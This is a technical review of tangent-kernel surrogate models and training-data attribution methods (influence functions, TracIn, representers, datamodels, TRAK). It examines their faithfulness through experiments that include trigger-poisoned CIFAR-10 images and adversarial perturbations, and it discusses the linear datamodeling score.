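Fitting the surrogate to the network's outputs instead of the labels usually reduced its agreement with the network, measured by τ. With the trace kernel on ResNet18, τ fell from 0.776 to 0.442, and on BERT-base it fell for every kernel. The only exception was the projected pseudo-kernel on ResNet18, where τ rose from 0.407 to 0.671.

The agreement may be poor because the network's function is not a weighted sum of similarities under its final kernel, so no choice of weights could reproduce it. That can't be the only reason, because the unnormalized last-layer kernel should be able to reproduce the class scores, yet the last-layer surrogate fitted to the outputs had a τ of only 0.63 on ResNet18 and 0.38 on BERT-base. Either the cosine normalization or the fitting procedure must have reduced the agreement considerably.

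The fitting procedure could plausibly explain the mismatch. SGDClassifier, which Engel and colleagues use for their main results, accepts only class labels as targets. Fitting to continuous outputs would have required a different method, and they don't say which loss they used, so they may have changed the loss along with the targets. It would help to know how closely each surrogate reproduced the network's outputs on the *training* images. A poor match there would point to the fit or the normalization, while a good match would mean that the surrogate doesn't generalize the way the network does.

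A surrogate trained on labels is best thought of as a second classifier that uses the network's measure of similarity. An unusual pattern in the network's predictions, such as overconfidence about one breed of dog, will appear in the surrogate's predictions only if it follows from the labels and the kernel.

Engel and colleagues suggest that labels work better because both models then solve the same optimization problem. If so, some of the agreement comes from the shared task, which makes the comparison with another network's kernel more important.

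### Unusual inputs

Most of these tests use new inputs that resemble the training data. People often want explanations for inputs that don't, such as images that someone has tampered with. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. A network trained on this data gives the target class to test images with the square. They then measured agreement on clean test images and on test images that all had the square:

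| Kernel | τ, clean images | τ, images with the square | Accuracy difference with the square (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.643 | 0.569 | +0.09 |
| Trace, unnormalized | 0.344 | 0.125 | +0.13 |
| Projected trace | 0.565 | 0.418 | +1.3 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 0.554 | 0.665 | −1.3 |
| Embedding | 0.430 | 0.261 | −13.98 |
| Last-layer | 0.552 | 0.454 | −81.25 |

Agreement fell on the tampered images for every kernel except the projected pseudo-kernel, which also had the highest τ on them. A different kernel was best on ordinary images.

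The last-layer kernel's results show why τ alone is not enough to judge a surrogate. Its accuracy on images with the yellow square was 81 points below the network's. The target class must count as correct here, because otherwise the network's accuracy would be too low to allow such a gap. The surrogate therefore almost completely failed to reproduce the square's effect. But its τ was 0.454, higher than the 0.418 of the projected trace kernel, which reproduced the effect very well.

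A surrogate can also get the spread of predictions across an ensemble wrong. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) studied a particle physics problem in which the uncertainty of an estimate matters as much as the estimate itself: reconstructing how the difference between up and down quarks in the proton varies with the share of the proton's momentum the quarks carry. They started from a known answer, simulated 248 measurements with realistic correlated noise, and tried to recover the answer with ensembles of networks, Gaussian processes and eNTK approximations.

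Methods with similar central estimates sometimes gave very different uncertainties. For the tangent kernels, the uncertainty depended on when in training the researchers computed the kernel. A kernel machine can thus match a network's best estimate and still be wrong about how much that estimate would vary.

The hardest test uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model fail. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten sevens from ones, and built support vector machines from the networks' eNTKs. They then used each model's gradients to search for the most damaging change to each image, limiting how much any pixel could change. The support vector machines were much more vulnerable than the networks.

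Engel and colleagues also applied input changes designed for a network to its support vector machine, and the reverse, and tried changes designed for independently trained models. Across these attacks, the errors of the support vector machines and the networks grew differently as larger changes were allowed. The researchers believe that their usual surrogates, which use logistic regression, have the same weakness.

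A surrogate that closely matches the network's outputs on ordinary images may still be a poor guide to what the network would do if someone altered a few pixels. An attack exploits how steeply the output changes with the input, and two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 10. The slope of a tangent-kernel surrogate depends on how the query's tangent features change with the input, which comparing outputs on ordinary images doesn't measure.

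## What the explanations show

For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the surrogate produces 50,000 attributions for each of ten classes, too many to read one by one. Readers can instead plot their distribution, look only at the most similar training images, or regroup the sum around patterns across the whole training set. The same prediction can look quite different depending on which method they use.

### Thousands of small contributions

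Engel and colleagues plotted the surrogate's estimate of how much the training images of each class contribute to each of ResNet18's class scores. For a test photograph of a silver car, the training images of cars add to the score for "car" and subtract from the scores for the other classes.

The plots also suggest reasons for some of the network's mistakes. ResNet18 classified a small boat resting on grass as a plane, and several of the surrogates made the same mistake. Plane images added a lot to the "plane" score, and no other class offset them. ResNet18 also classified an inflatable boat as a frog, even though the largest positive contribution came from cat images. Images of other classes subtracted so much from the "cat" score that "frog" ended up ahead. A list of similar images would not show this, because it leaves out the subtractions.

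A class can be expected to add to its own score and subtract from the others, because the fit tends to give members of a class positive weights and everything else negative ones. Almost any kernel that groups images by class would produce this pattern, so exceptions to it are more informative.

Engel and colleagues never saw a few training images dominate a prediction. In their plots, the average attribution from a class always lay within the middle half of that class's attributions, so outliers did not pull it far from typical values.

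This check is fairly weak. Suppose a class has 5,000 images whose attributions are spread evenly from 0 to 0.002 and add up to 5. If ten of them rose to 0.2 each, those ten would supply 29% of the new total, but the average would be only 0.0014, still inside the middle half of the attributions (0.0005 to 0.0015). Reporting how much of the total comes from the largest attributions would be more direct. The plots do mark some outliers. For one test image, individual frog and horse images made large positive contributions, although the average contributions of their classes were slightly negative.

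If the attributions are as evenly spread as they appear in the plots, a list of the top five images can be very misleading. Suppose 5,000 car images contribute 0.001 each on average, and the top five contribute 0.004 each. Those five may look very similar to the query, but together they account for 0.02 of the class's total contribution of 5, or 0.4%. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing the top images without the rest of the distribution is potentially misleading, and that methods of explaining by example are based on the mistaken assumption that a few examples are enough.

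The experiments included no human users, so the results don't show whether people understand a network better from a full distribution than from five pictures.

### How the surrogate's design affects the spread

The spread partly results from cosine normalization. Without it, the middle half of the attributions covered a much narrower range. Engel and colleagues generally saw the same difference between normalized and unnormalized kernels, and they believe normalization smooths out the contributions.

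Without normalization, the similarity between a query and training image xᵢ is proportional to s(xᵢ), the length of the image's tangent features. With a penalty on the squared weights, the fitted weight of xᵢ is also proportional to s(xᵢ). The attribution is the product of the two, so it grows with s(xᵢ)². If two training images have tangent features pointing in the same direction, but one has features three times as long, its attribution is nine times as large. Normalization removes this difference.

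The better argument for normalizing the tangent features is that the normalized surrogates followed the networks more closely. It is less clear that the length of the features should be removed for its own sake. Long tangent features mean that the output on an image responds strongly to changes in the parameters, which might be a good reason to give the image more credit.

The penalty on squared weights also favors spreading weight over many small values. The penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 but only 0.01 for a hundred weights of 0.01, whereas a penalty on absolute values would be 1 in both cases. Splitting a large offset into equal shares also makes the bulk look more important.

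### Retraining gives sparser attributions

Estimates based on retraining often single out far fewer examples. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded every network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They fitted a linear model to predict this margin based on which images the network was trained on. Each coefficient estimates how much including one training image changes the margin.

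Their fit penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. They chose this penalty because they expected a prediction not to depend on every training image, so some of the sparsity comes from their assumption. An unpenalized fit to all 300,000 networks predicted new cases worse than a penalized fit to 10,000. This shows that the fit needs some penalty, but a different one might have worked as well without making the coefficients sparse.

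The removal experiments are better evidence. Ilyas and colleagues used the coefficients to choose training images to delete, then retrained the networks. For about half of the 300 test images, deleting about 250 or fewer training images was enough to make the retrained networks wrong on average. For a fifth, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the estimated set in over 90% of cases.

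This is compatible with an even spread of attributions, because a training example's term in the sum is a different quantity from the effect of removing that example. For example, suppose kernel ridge regression with λ = 1 is trained on 1,000 identical copies of an example with label 4 and one other example, B, with label 1. Each training example has similarity 1 to itself, the copies have similarity 0 to B, and the query has similarity 1 to all 1,001 training examples.

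Each of the 1,000 copies gets a weight of 4/1001, or about 0.004, and B gets 0.5. The prediction is about 4.5, and the copies supply 89% of it. If we delete B and refit, the prediction falls by 0.5, but if we delete one copy instead, it falls by only 0.000004 because the weights of the other 999 increase. If we fitted a linear model to predictions from random halves of the training set, the copies' joint contribution would always be close to 4, so it would become part of the constant and only B would have a noticeable coefficient.

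Thousands of ordinary car photographs can partly replace one another even though they aren't identical, but an unusual photograph may have no substitute. The surrogate's attributions also describe a single checkpoint, whereas Ilyas and colleagues describe the average behavior of many networks trained in the same way.

Even the sparse results don't support a list of five images. For half of the test images, the estimated number of deletions needed to reverse the classification was above 250, which is 5% of a class. Removing the entire score is a larger change than reversing the classification.

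*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that datamodels still take a lot of compute because they require training so many networks. *STRIDE* avoids this by learning small adjustments to a language model's activations that imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data. It found a median of about 55 influential examples per query for pretraining data, but between about 17,000 and 81,000 for fine-tuning data.

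The low number of influential examples is weak evidence that influence is sparse. In its largest pretraining experiment, *STRIDE* used 1,000 subsets to estimate the influence of 11.4 million examples. Infinitely many sets of influence values fit such data equally well, and a penalty on absolute values selects a sparse one.

### The nearest training images

A simpler way to use the kernel is to ignore the fitted weights and look up the training examples most similar to the query. Engel and colleagues tested this on the network whose training data they had tampered with by adding yellow squares and false labels. For each test image, with or without the square, they found the five most similar training images and flagged the test image if at least three of them had been tampered with.

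Precision is the share of flagged images that have the square, and recall is the share of images with the square that the rule flags.

| Kernel | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| Trace, unnormalized | 99.99 | 99.97 |
| Projected trace | 99.99 | 99.97 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| Embedding | 99.71 | 100.00 |
| Last-layer | 1.65 | 50.61 |

With 10,000 images in each test set, the trace kernel's precision corresponds to about one false alarm.

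The precision and recall reported for the last-layer kernel can't both be right. The clean and tampered test sets are the same size, so with a recall of 50.61%, precision would be at least about 34% even if the rule flagged every clean image. The two numbers may be swapped. In that case the rule caught almost none of the tampered images, and about half of its flags were false alarms, which is no better than chance. That would still be strange, because the network computes its class scores from the same activations that this kernel compares.

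The test is also quite easy. All the tampered images share a conspicuous square, and the embedding kernel does almost as well as the tangent kernels without using any gradients. The unnormalized trace kernel also traces the square nearly perfectly, although its surrogate agrees poorly with the network on these images, so good tracing doesn't show that a surrogate is faithful. The flagging rule also requires knowing which training images are tampered. Otherwise, a person would have to notice the square in the nearest images.

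For ordinary photographs, the nearest training images can suggest what the network responds to. ResNet18 classified a bird on a diagonal wire as a plane, and many of the training images nearest to it under the trace kernel also had a strong diagonal, regardless of their subject. It classified a person sitting on the nose of a plane as a horse, and the nearest images included people riding horses. Similarity under the embedding kernel seemed to depend mainly on background color. Many of the images nearest to a puppy in front of a pink background also had pink backgrounds.

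Such resemblances are easy to find after the fact. For the boat on grass and the inflatable boat, the nearest images were so varied that Engel and colleagues saw a possible weakness in the method. One could test the diagonal theory by editing the wire out of the photograph and checking whether the classification changes.

A similar image also does not necessarily support the prediction, because its weight may be negative or close to zero. Engel and colleagues suggest using a nearest-neighbor classifier as the surrogate instead. Its output would depend only on the few images shown, so they would fully explain the surrogate's output, though someone would still have to check that its predictions match the network's.

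### Neighborhoods of superconductors

In scientific data, similarities can be interesting even if they don't explain a particular prediction. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the neighbors of individual compounds in their superconductor network, using the distance

d(x,x')² = (K(x,x) + K(x',x') − 2K(x,x')) / (K(x,x) + K(x',x')).

This measure is 0 for identical tangent features and 1 for orthogonal ones. Unlike a cosine, it also distinguishes inputs whose tangent features differ only in length.

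The nearest neighbors of CeCoIn₅ were mostly versions of the same compound with small amounts of other elements added. A second group, farther away and separated from the first by a gap in distance, included YbRh₂Si₂. The two compounds have no elements in common, but both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were much heavier than normal. The training data contained no label for this behavior.

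The neighborhoods also don't simply group compounds by transition temperature. For a copper-oxide superconductor with a transition temperature of about 80 kelvin, even very close neighbors had transition temperatures about 20 kelvin higher or lower.

This result is suggestive, but it is hard to tell how unusual it is. Kaplan and colleagues show the neighborhoods of only two compounds, which they chose themselves, from a dataset of 16,414. It would help to know what fraction of the compounds in that outer group are heavy-fermion materials, and what fraction one would expect by chance. The lack of shared elements is also less remarkable than it sounds. The convolutional network applies the same weights to different parts of the list of elements, so compounds with different elements can still have similar gradients.

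The researchers also mapped all the compounds so that distances on the map approximate the unnormalized tangent-kernel distances. Two dimensions captured 92% of the variance. An algorithm divided the map into eight clusters, which the researchers then named by looking at the compounds nearest each center. Some clusters matched known families, such as copper-oxide and iron-based superconductors, while others were hard to label. The clusters' average separation scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, where 0 means overlapping and 1 means perfectly separated, so the boundaries are rather blurred.

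### From examples to eigenvectors

The coordinates on that map come from the leading eigenvectors of the centered kernel matrix. Eigenvectors can also make a prediction easier to interpret when its attributions are spread over thousands of examples.

An eigenvector u_a of K(X,X), with eigenvalue μ_a, assigns one number to each training example. It can also assign a score to any new input:

ψ_a(x) = Σᵢ u_a(i) K(x,xᵢ)

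Take the eigenvectors to have length 1 and to be orthogonal to one another. For any list of weights α, the surrogate's sum then becomes

Σᵢ αᵢ K(x,xᵢ) = Σ_a (u_a·α) ψ_a(x).

The prediction is the same, but there is now one term per eigenvector. In kernel ridge regression, u_a·α equals (u_a·y)/(μ_a + λ), and on a training input ψ_a(xᵢ) is μ_a u_a(i). The eigenvector's contribution there is

μ_a/(μ_a + λ) × (u_a·y) × u_a(i).

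An eigenvector therefore matters if its pattern appears in the labels and its eigenvalue isn't small compared with λ. An eigenvector orthogonal to the labels contributes nothing, however large its eigenvalue.

Suppose two training examples each have similarity 2 with themselves and 1 with each other, the labels are 3 and 1, and λ = 1. The fitted weights are 1 and 0, so the prediction at the first example is 2, and all of it comes from that example. The same prediction can also be split by eigenvector. The eigenvector (1,1)/√2, with eigenvalue 3, represents what the two examples have in common and contributes 1.5. The eigenvector (1,−1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, represents what distinguishes them and contributes the other 0.5.

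Such an explanation is useful only if people can interpret the eigenvectors. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* tests this in networks whose internal features researchers already know. An early version from 2025 included tiny networks trained to compress 50 features into a smaller hidden layer. The leading eigenvectors matched individual features after a rescaling to account for how much the loss weighted each one.

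Another experiment used a network with one hidden layer, trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 29 (so that 20 + 15 gives 6). Such networks are known to solve the task with sine and cosine waves. The kernel's eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first 56 eigenvectors covered almost exactly the same space as the waves in a and in b, and the next 56 covered the waves in a + b and a − b. For the waves in a + b, the overlap was 26.5 out of 28, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

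The waves in a and b were present before training, because they follow from the structure of the data and the architecture. The waves in a + b are better evidence that eigenvectors reveal learned features, because their overlap with the kernel grew during training, and grew fastest around the time the network suddenly began to generalize to new pairs.

A small transformer trained on the same kind of task provides a stricter test because it uses only a few frequencies, and its random initialization affects which ones. The leading eigenvectors of the kernels for individual layers matched waves at those frequencies, with overlaps of at least 3.86 out of 4.

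But these results match whole groups of eigenvectors to whole groups of features. A single eigenvector may mix several waves, which are much easier to separate if one already knows what to look for.

The work then applies the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories. For each of the 18 layers, it computes the 25 leading eigenvectors of a kernel restricted to one weight matrix. It tests whether any of them identify grammatical features of the next word the model predicts, such as whether it is a noun or in the past tense. The best eigenvector is chosen on half of the passages and scored on the other half.

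The eigenvectors scored higher than the leading directions of variation in the model's activations on 13 of 14 features. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above one without it. For nouns, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 and the activations 0.964. For plurals, the scores were 0.799 and 0.718. The activations did better only on the third person. This comparison may favor the eigenvectors somewhat, because they come from gradients of the model's output, and the grammatical features describe that output.

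These are correlations, and the experiments don't test whether changing the model along an eigenvector would change its predictions. The experiments also don't measure how much each eigenvector contributes to a particular prediction, which would require fitted weights as in the formula above. For Gemma, the eigenvectors describe patterns across the test passages instead of the training data, so they can't be used to trace a prediction back to that data.

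## How the surrogate relates to influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK

The surrogate's attribution for a training example is a weight times a similarity to the query, αᵢK(x,xᵢ). Tsai and colleagues call attributions of this form generalized representers and show that several older methods also produce them. The methods differ in how they compute the weight and which kernel they use.

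Of these methods, representer points is the most similar to the surrogate. It also fits a kernel machine, but it uses the last-layer kernel and fits the network's outputs instead of the labels.

TracIn requires no fitting. At each of a few saved checkpoints, it weights the eNTK by the step size times the negative derivative of the training example's loss, then sums the results. This is a coarse version of the sum behind the path kernel. Because both the weight and the kernel change between checkpoints, TracIn is a sum of several generalized representers.

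Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a training example counted slightly more in the loss. The estimate is proportional to a weight times a similarity. The weight is minus the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the network's output at the end of training. The similarity is ∇f(x;θ)·H⁻¹∇f(xᵢ;θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives less importance to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

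Tsai and colleagues also propose tracking representers. These use one fixed kernel, such as the eNTK at the final checkpoint, but weight each training example by the sum of its loss derivatives over every training step that used it.

| Method | Weight of a training example | Similarity to the query | Checkpoints | Label for the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-kernel surrogate | Fitted | Tangent features | The explained checkpoint | Not needed |
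| Representer points | Fitted | Inputs to the last layer | Final | Not needed |
| TracIn | Loss derivative times step size, at each checkpoint | Tangent features at each checkpoint | Several from one run | Needed to explain the loss |
| Influence functions | Final loss derivative | Tangent features, corrected for curvature | Final | Needed to explain the loss |
| Tracking representers | Loss derivatives added up over training | Any fixed kernel | One for the kernel, every step for the weights | Not needed |
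| TRAK | 1 minus the probability of the correct class | Projected tangent features, corrected for curvature | Final ones from several runs | Needed with more than two classes |

A method that explains the loss on the query, rather than an output, needs the query's label. For a network with one output, switching between the two multiplies every attribution by the same number, so the choice hardly matters. With several classes, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, and the weights depend on the label. Tsai and colleagues explain outputs throughout and adapt TracIn to do the same.

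### Influence functions in terms of the kernel

For the squared loss, influence functions have a simple approximate formula in terms of the eNTK. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i and rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ;θ) for its remaining error. If the example gets extra weight ε, the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε = −∇ℓᵢ. For the squared loss, ∇ℓᵢ = −rᵢ∇f(xᵢ;θ), so the output at x changes at the rate

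∇f(x;θ)·dθ/dε = rᵢ ∇f(x;θ)·H⁻¹∇f(xᵢ;θ).

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the tangent features of the training examples. The Hessian H is JᵀJ minus the sum of each error rⱼ times the second derivatives of the corresponding output. The Gauss–Newton approximation drops that sum, which is reasonable if the errors are small or the network is nearly linear in its parameters. A network with more parameters than training examples also needs a penalty to make JᵀJ invertible, so H becomes JᵀJ + λI.

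The matrix K of similarities among the training inputs is JJᵀ. Multiplying out both sides confirms that (JᵀJ + λI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(K + λI), and therefore

(JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹.

Column i of Jᵀ is ∇f(xᵢ;θ), so the influence of example i on the output at x is approximately

rᵢ [K(x,X)(K + λI)⁻¹]ᵢ.

If the query is a training input xⱼ, this is rᵢ times the entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹ in row j and column i.

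Kaplan and colleagues derive the same formula for their superconductor network, then study distances computed from K alone as a label-independent stand-in for influence. This substitution may matter a good deal. Fewer than ten directions in their kernel have eigenvalues between 10⁶ and 10⁹, and these dominate the distances. But in K(K + λI)⁻¹, an eigenvalue μ becomes μ/(μ + λ), so all directions with eigenvalues well above λ count almost equally. Two compounds can therefore be close neighbors under K and still have little influence on each other's predictions.

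### Why the surrogate's term is a different number

Kernel ridge regression has weights α = (K + λI)⁻¹y. Its remaining errors are y − Kα = λα, so αᵢ = rᵢ/λ, where rᵢ is now the surrogate's own error. The surrogate's term for example i is therefore

rᵢ K(x,xᵢ)/λ.

If the surrogate and the network make the same errors on the training set, this term and the influence formula contain the same rᵢ and differ only in the similarity. The surrogate's term compares the query with only one training example. The influence formula also accounts for how the other training examples would offset a change in this one's weight. The two nearly agree when λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of K, because (K + λI)⁻¹ is then close to I/λ.

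Kernel ridge regression also has an exact formula for the effect of completely removing training example i and refitting. The prediction falls by the example's influence divided by 1 − h, where h is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹.

Take the earlier example with two identical copies of x1 (label 3), one x2 (label 2) and λ = 1. For the query (1,1), the numbers are:

| Training example | Surrogate's term | Influence | Drop after removal and refitting |
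|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of x1 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| x2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The surrogate's terms rank a copy of x1 above x2, while influence and removal both rank x2 well above a copy of x1. The surrogate's order is wrong in this case even though the kernel machine is the model being explained, not an approximation of it.

### TRAK's five steps

TRAK applies the idea of removal to a linear approximation of the network. For an example z with input x and label y, it explains the log-odds of the correct class, f(z;θ) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the softmax probability of that class. Written in terms of f, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−f)), the loss of a yes-or-no logistic regression, no matter how many classes there are. *TRAK* then takes these steps:

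1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters θ\*, which is f(z;θ\*) + ∇f(z;θ\*)·(θ − θ\*). Training this approximation is a logistic regression with tangent features as inputs.
2. Project the tangent features of each example to a shorter list of m numbers, φ(z), to save computation.
3. Estimate the effect of leaving out each training example, using a formula for logistic regression.
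4. Do this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score toward zero by a fixed amount, setting it to exactly zero if it is smaller than that amount.

At θ\*, TRAK's linear approximation gives exactly the trained network's outputs because it uses those outputs as its starting point, whereas the surrogate from a single checkpoint has to be fitted to match them. For TRAK to work, the approximation must also remain good at the parameters that training on a reduced dataset would reach.

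The leave-one-out formula takes a single step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump from the full-data solution to an estimate of the solution without example i. The estimated effect of example i on the log-odds at z is

(1 − pᵢ) φ(z)·A⁻¹φᵢ / (1 − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢ·A⁻¹φᵢ), with A = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)φⱼφⱼᵀ.

The factor 1 − pᵢ corresponds to the error rᵢ in the squared-loss formula, and the denominator corresponds to 1 − h. In tests, *TRAK*'s researchers found that the denominator and the factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in A made little difference, so they dropped both. With Φ for the matrix whose rows are the projected features φᵢ, this leaves

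(1 − pᵢ) φ(z)·(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ.

Influence functions with a Gauss–Newton approximation give the same expression. Projection may explain why the denominator hardly matters. The quantity subtracted from 1 in the denominator averages exactly m/N over the N training examples, which is 0.08 for m = 4,000 projected dimensions and N = 50,000 images.

Projection also replaces the penalty λ. Without either, JᵀJ would be singular for a network with more parameters than examples. Letting λ shrink to zero wouldn't help much, because K(K + λI)⁻¹ approaches the identity if K is invertible, and the formula would then imply that each training example influences no training output except its own.

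TRAK averages over networks, so it describes the typical behavior of a training procedure, as datamodels do, rather than a single checkpoint. Training each network on a random subset is also meant to help with duplicate training examples, presumably because some networks will have seen only one copy.

The last step, thresholding, relies on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one prediction. TRAK uses the threshold that gives the best linear datamodeling score on the networks already trained. After thresholding, a TRAK score is no longer exactly a weight times a similarity.

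### Scoring attributions by retraining

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether attributions predict what happens when the training set changes. For one query, an evaluator draws M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training set, all of the same size, and retrains on each of them. Let F(Sⱼ) be the average output at the query over networks trained on Sⱼ with different random seeds, and let τᵢ be the attribution of training example i. Then

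LDS = Spearman correlation, over the M subsets, between F(Sⱼ) and Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} τᵢ.

The final score is the average over many queries. It is 1 if the summed attributions always put the subsets in the right order, and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Only the order counts, so the attributions can be in any units and don't have to add up to the output. The surrogate's offset doesn't affect the score either, because it is split equally among the examples and the subsets are equally large, so it adds the same amount to every sum.

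*TRAK* introduced this score in 2023 and reported tests on image classifiers and BERT. Each test used 100 random halves of the training set, with five networks trained on each half. TRAK scored about as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation, and influence functions and TracIn scored much worse. Datamodels are linear models that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to the results of many retraining runs.

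On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 with 100 independently trained networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs. In another test with a smaller projection, it scored 0.100 with networks trained for one epoch and 0.308 with networks trained for 25. These scores are all far below 1, so even the best practical method of its time predicted only part of what retraining would do.

TRAK's individual scores also agreed only loosely with those of datamodels: the rank correlation was 0.26 among training examples with nonzero datamodel scores. Scores for single examples can be quite inaccurate, but their sums over 25,000 images can still rank the subsets fairly well because many of the errors cancel.

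The LDS itself contains noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, point out that averaging over a few seeds leaves some randomness in the retrained outputs, which pulls the score toward zero. For the ordinary Pearson correlation, the measured value is

true correlation / √(1 + q/R),

where R is the number of seeds per subset and q is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the median q was 3.43. With five seeds, the measured correlation is then only about 77% of the true one. If the same ratio applied to TRAK's test, its 0.355 would correspond to about 0.46 without noise.

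For BERT and GPT-2, q was only 0.19 and 0.39, so the correction would be small. Comparing scores from studies with different networks or numbers of seeds is therefore risky. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. Their method reproduces the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer retraining runs.

Averaging can't fix the assumption that effects add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Among the six subsets of two groups, {1,2} and {3,4} give 0 and the other four give 1. Whatever scores the four groups are given, {1,2} and {3,4} are equally far from the middle of the predicted order, on opposite sides. Their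 average rank therefore equals that of the other pairs, so the LDS is zero.

TRAK no longer has the highest LDS in every setting. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with several others, including TRAK, on datasets that combine text, images, audio or tables. The method's LDS was about 50% higher than the strongest competitor's on traffic accident prediction and about 66% higher on average over six other tasks. Its "kernel surrogate", like the one in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026), takes a choice of training data as input and predicts the result of training on it, so it differs from a tangent-kernel surrogate.

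*Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, compares the LDS of MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. The comparison leaves out TRAK, so it doesn't show how far newer methods have surpassed TRAK.

### Which of TRAK's approximations do damage

An LDS doesn't show which of TRAK's steps causes the errors. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes linearization, projection and the leave-one-out formula separately. It compares two extreme cases: a query identical to the training example, which the example should influence strongly, and a query independent of the training set, which it should influence weakly.

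Let N be the number of training examples and B the length of the parameter vector that generated the data, which the theory takes to be large. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the sizes are:

| Quantity | Identical query | Independent query |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | B²/N | B/N |
| Error from linearization | B²/N | B/N |
| Error from the leave-one-out formula | B²/N^1.5 | B/N^1.5 |

The linearization error is as large as the influence itself, so the estimated values are inaccurate. But strong influences remain about B times larger than weak ones, so TRAK can still distinguish them. The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller by a factor of √N and hardly matters.

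Projection is the risky step because it shrinks strong influences more than weak ones. With d parameters and m projected dimensions, strong influences shrink to about m/d of their original size, and weak ones to about √(m/d). The simplified formula shows why. Its similarities among the N training examples form the matrix Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ, which projects onto an m-dimensional space. The diagonal entries add up to m, so they average m/N. The squares of the entries in any row add up to that row's diagonal entry, so a typical off-diagonal entry has size about √m/N. Reducing the dimensions to a hundredth therefore makes an example's similarity to itself 100 times smaller, but its similarity to other examples only 10 times smaller. Tong and colleagues estimate that m must be much larger than d/B² to keep strong and weak influences distinguishable.

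They checked this on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. Their strictest measure is the 5th percentile of the strong influences divided by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. When this ratio is above 1, nearly all the strong influences are larger than nearly all the weak ones.

| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
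| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

Linearization made both percentiles 60% to 80% too large, so the ratio barely changed. The separation was gone at a tenth of the original dimensions. Behavior on CIFAR-10 was similar, but those results are harder to compare with the theory because the conditions were less controlled.

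The main proofs assume a smooth network, a well-behaved Hessian, and fewer parameters than training examples. Most networks that people want to explain have far more parameters than examples. The projection that Engel and colleagues used for ResNet18 keeps less than a thousandth of the dimensions. TRAK had a clearly positive LDS on large networks in 2023, although one might expect it to fail at such ratios if the theory applied unchanged. Projection may do less harm there because it also provides the regularization the formula requires.

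The surrogate is less exposed to this problem than TRAK, which has to invert a matrix built from the projected gradients. The surrogate uses the inner products of those gradients directly, and random projection preserves inner products well.

### Weights that vanish when the network fits its data

Influence functions and TRAK give an example a weight close to zero if the network fits it almost perfectly, but removing the example can still change the prediction. If λ is reduced to 0.01 in the kernel ridge example, the error on x2 is only 0.02, and its influence on the query is also about 0.02. But removing x2 and refitting lowers the prediction by 1.98. The exact formula gets this right because it divides the influence by 1 − h, which is about 0.01 here.

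Tsai and colleagues tested different weights by deleting training data. For each query, they removed the examples with the most negative attributions, retrained, and measured how much the query's score rose, averaging over deletions of up to a tenth of the data. A larger average rise means the method was better at finding examples that had held the score down. They used small convolutional networks on two-class versions of four datasets.

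| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final eNTK, weights from the fitted surrogate | 1.88 | 2.27 | not computed | not computed |
| Final eNTK, final loss derivatives | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
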